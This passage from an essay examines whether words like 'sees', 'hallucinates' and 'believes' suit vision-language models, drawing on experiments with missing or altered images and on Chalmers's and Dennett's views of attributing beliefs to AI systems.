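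*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared encoders with complete models built around them. The encoders' weights were the same in both, so any loss of accuracy had to arise after the encoder. In one task, the model had to find the same point in two photographs of a scene taken from different angles or in different light. Comparing the vectors from the encoder DINOv2 gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, but the complete model was right 17.0% of the time, less often than with a blank picture (25.1%). The information needed for the task remained available through most of the language model's layers. Changing the prompt helped little, and further training helped most when it changed the language model rather than the encoder.

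These comparisons somewhat favour the encoder, because the researchers chose in advance which vectors to compare and how, while the language model has to work that out from the question. The language model is also not always the weak point. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that when researchers limited how far the vectors for different parts of a picture could draw on one another, the language model largely made up for the loss.

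### What "sees" adds to "encodes"

"The model encodes the slant" means someone could recover the slant from its activations. By that standard, the wolf classifier encoded dusk, even though the dusk unit had no effect on any label. "The model sees the slant" suggests much more. If a person sees a wolf in a photograph, we expect her to give a different answer when someone replaces the wolf with a husky, to notice if there is no photograph, and to be able to match or trace what she sees even if she has no name for it.

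Current models meet these expectations unevenly. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced an object in a picture with another one and asked models whether the original object was there. The models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases, and they almost never chose an "unknown" option when the picture was missing. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models gave the usual answer to a well-known visual illusion even after the researchers changed the picture to make that answer wrong. The experiments with squiggles show that a model can do much worse when it has no word for something.

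A mechanistic description would state separately which image tokens carry information about the object, whether the answer depends on them, and what happens when an experimenter changes them. This is longer and less convenient than using one word for many tasks, but it can account for a model that uses the picture for one question and does not use it for the next. It also helps an engineer decide what to repair. If the information is missing from the image tokens, the encoder needs work. If it is present but has no effect on the answer, further training of the language model is more likely to help.

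"Sees" is still reasonable shorthand when a model's answers depend on the right part of the picture across many tasks. Saying that a model "sees" in this sense is a claim about what causes its answers, and one can accept it without deciding whether the model has visual experience or whether its states have content.

### "Hallucinates"

People usually say that a model hallucinates when it describes something that isn't in the picture. The word is useful as a warning that a confident and detailed answer may be false. It also has a clear standard of correctness, which comes from what the model's English sentences mean. If there is no fracture, "There is a fracture" is false whether or not any state inside the model misrepresents the bone.

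Asadi and colleagues think "hallucination" describes their results poorly. They reserve it for invented details in an otherwise legitimate task, such as an extra object in a real picture, and use "mirage" for answers based on a picture the model never received. A mirage can be correct, so checking answers for errors won't reliably reveal it. If a program accidentally fails to send an X-ray, for example, the model may still return a plausible diagnosis.

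"Hallucinates" also suggests that the model is reporting something like a visual experience, which an experiment in *Mirage* makes hard to maintain. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it scored higher than the leading vision-language models and, on average, more than 10% higher than radiologists. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual features, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from those in the benchmark. The wording of the questions and the patterns in the answers were enough to produce the scores and the explanations.

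*Mirage Probes* (2026) replaces the word "hallucinates" with a measure of how similar two responses are: M(x, q), the model's response to picture x and question q, and M(∅, q), its response to the question alone. A close match suggests that the model may not be using the picture, though it could also have reached the same answer from the picture in one case and from the text in the other. The test can detect correct answers that don't depend on the picture, which the word "hallucinates" would lead people to overlook.

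The comparison does little to explain why a model gives one false description rather than another, so researchers also need to look at training and context. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind, and it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. People may be more likely to ask for a diagnosis, or to write about one, when something is wrong, and the model could have learned that pattern from text.

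### "Believes", and Chalmers's proposal

Zhang and colleagues summarize their results on slant as "the model knows the geometry but does not say it". Liu (2026) draws a similar contrast in the title *Seeing but Not Believing*. That study found that models often carry reliable evidence about the answer in their deeper layers but use it poorly, and that masking the picture to highlight the relevant regions improved their accuracy without training.

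If a person believes that a roof slants at 40°, we expect her to say so when asked, to agree that it is steeper than 20°, and to choose suitable shoes before climbing it. Beliefs combine with one another and with goals, so one belief can help explain many actions. The probe on the image tokens gives us no reason to expect any of this from the model. It shows only that the slant can be recovered from the tokens, and the model's answers hardly varied with the slant. We can describe this result without suggesting that the model is withholding what it knows: the image tokens carry information about the slant, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

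Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. With pictures too, a model with active states for "dog", "cat" and "chasing" might represent either animal as the chaser.

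Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought-logging" program that would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The logging program would use the system's weights, activations and history, and facts about its environment where these matter.

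Many people deny that AI systems have minds and would therefore deny that they have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing generalised attitudes, which require representational content but not a mind. A thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

The slant experiment shows how hard it would be to write such a log. Chalmers notes that most theories of content rely on the information a state carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Suppose the real slant is 37° and the model answers 45°. The information in the image tokens supports the entry "37°", while the output supports "45°". If both are required, perhaps neither entry counts as a judgement about the slant, and the log would be clearer if it gave the two numbers and where they came from.

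Chalmers also discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edit had given the model a new belief, we would expect the travel advice but not the second result. Both results fit a description of the edit as a change in what the model writes after "Eiffel Tower", but that description gives less reason to expect the travel advice.

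### Predictive success and human expectations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett justified such attributions differently. We can often predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes what the board shows, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy reliably predicts its behaviour in a wide range of cases, whether or not each belief corresponds to a separate sentence-like state inside the system.

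Chalmers groups Dennett's approach with older ones that interpret people from their behaviour alone, and prefers to include the internal mechanisms. Cases where the picture is missing seem to support Chalmers, because a model's description of an imaginary X-ray can look just like its description of a real one. But Dennett's strategy doesn't have to rely on a single answer, since an observer can tell the two cases apart without looking inside the model by removing the picture or changing what it shows. On Dennett's view, a good benchmark score is not enough to justify an attribution, which has to keep predicting correctly when conditions change.

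The main objection to mentalistic words such as "seeing" is that they lead us to expect models to behave like people. Asadi and colleagues point out that a person given a picture and a question will look at the picture, because nobody has memorised enough text to answer without it. A model has learned from so much text that answering from the question alone may be easier.

Asadi and colleagues also report a result that is hard to predict from human psychology. GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when they told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent the same questions without mentioning this. Saying that the model believed there was a picture unless it was told otherwise explains why it described one only when the missing picture went unmentioned. It doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because a person who learned that the picture was missing would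 still have the same clues in the text and every reason to use them. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes, but they have not identified the mechanism.

Chalmers accepts that much of human psychology may not apply to AI systems, but he expects one principle to hold: a system acts in ways it represents as bringing about its goals. We can predict little from this principle without specifying the goal. The drop in accuracy is puzzling if GPT-5.1's goal was to answer correctly, and less surprising if its goal was to respond as people usually do when asked to guess. But the experiment's only evidence for the second goal is the drop itself.

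Chalmers considers the objection that an algorithm could explain everything without attitudes such as belief. He replies that an algorithmic explanation might be too complicated for people to follow, might miss generalisations, and would not give the system's reasons, though he grants that it will often predict better. The difficulty of following the algorithm supports only a practical need for attitudes, and a causal summary can be as general as an attribution of belief. The point about reasons is stronger where a system pursues one goal by different means in different circumstances, as a chess program does. It is weaker for a model that names the animal in a photograph, because an experimenter can find out whether the answer depends on the picture, the wording of the question or both by changing them one at a time.
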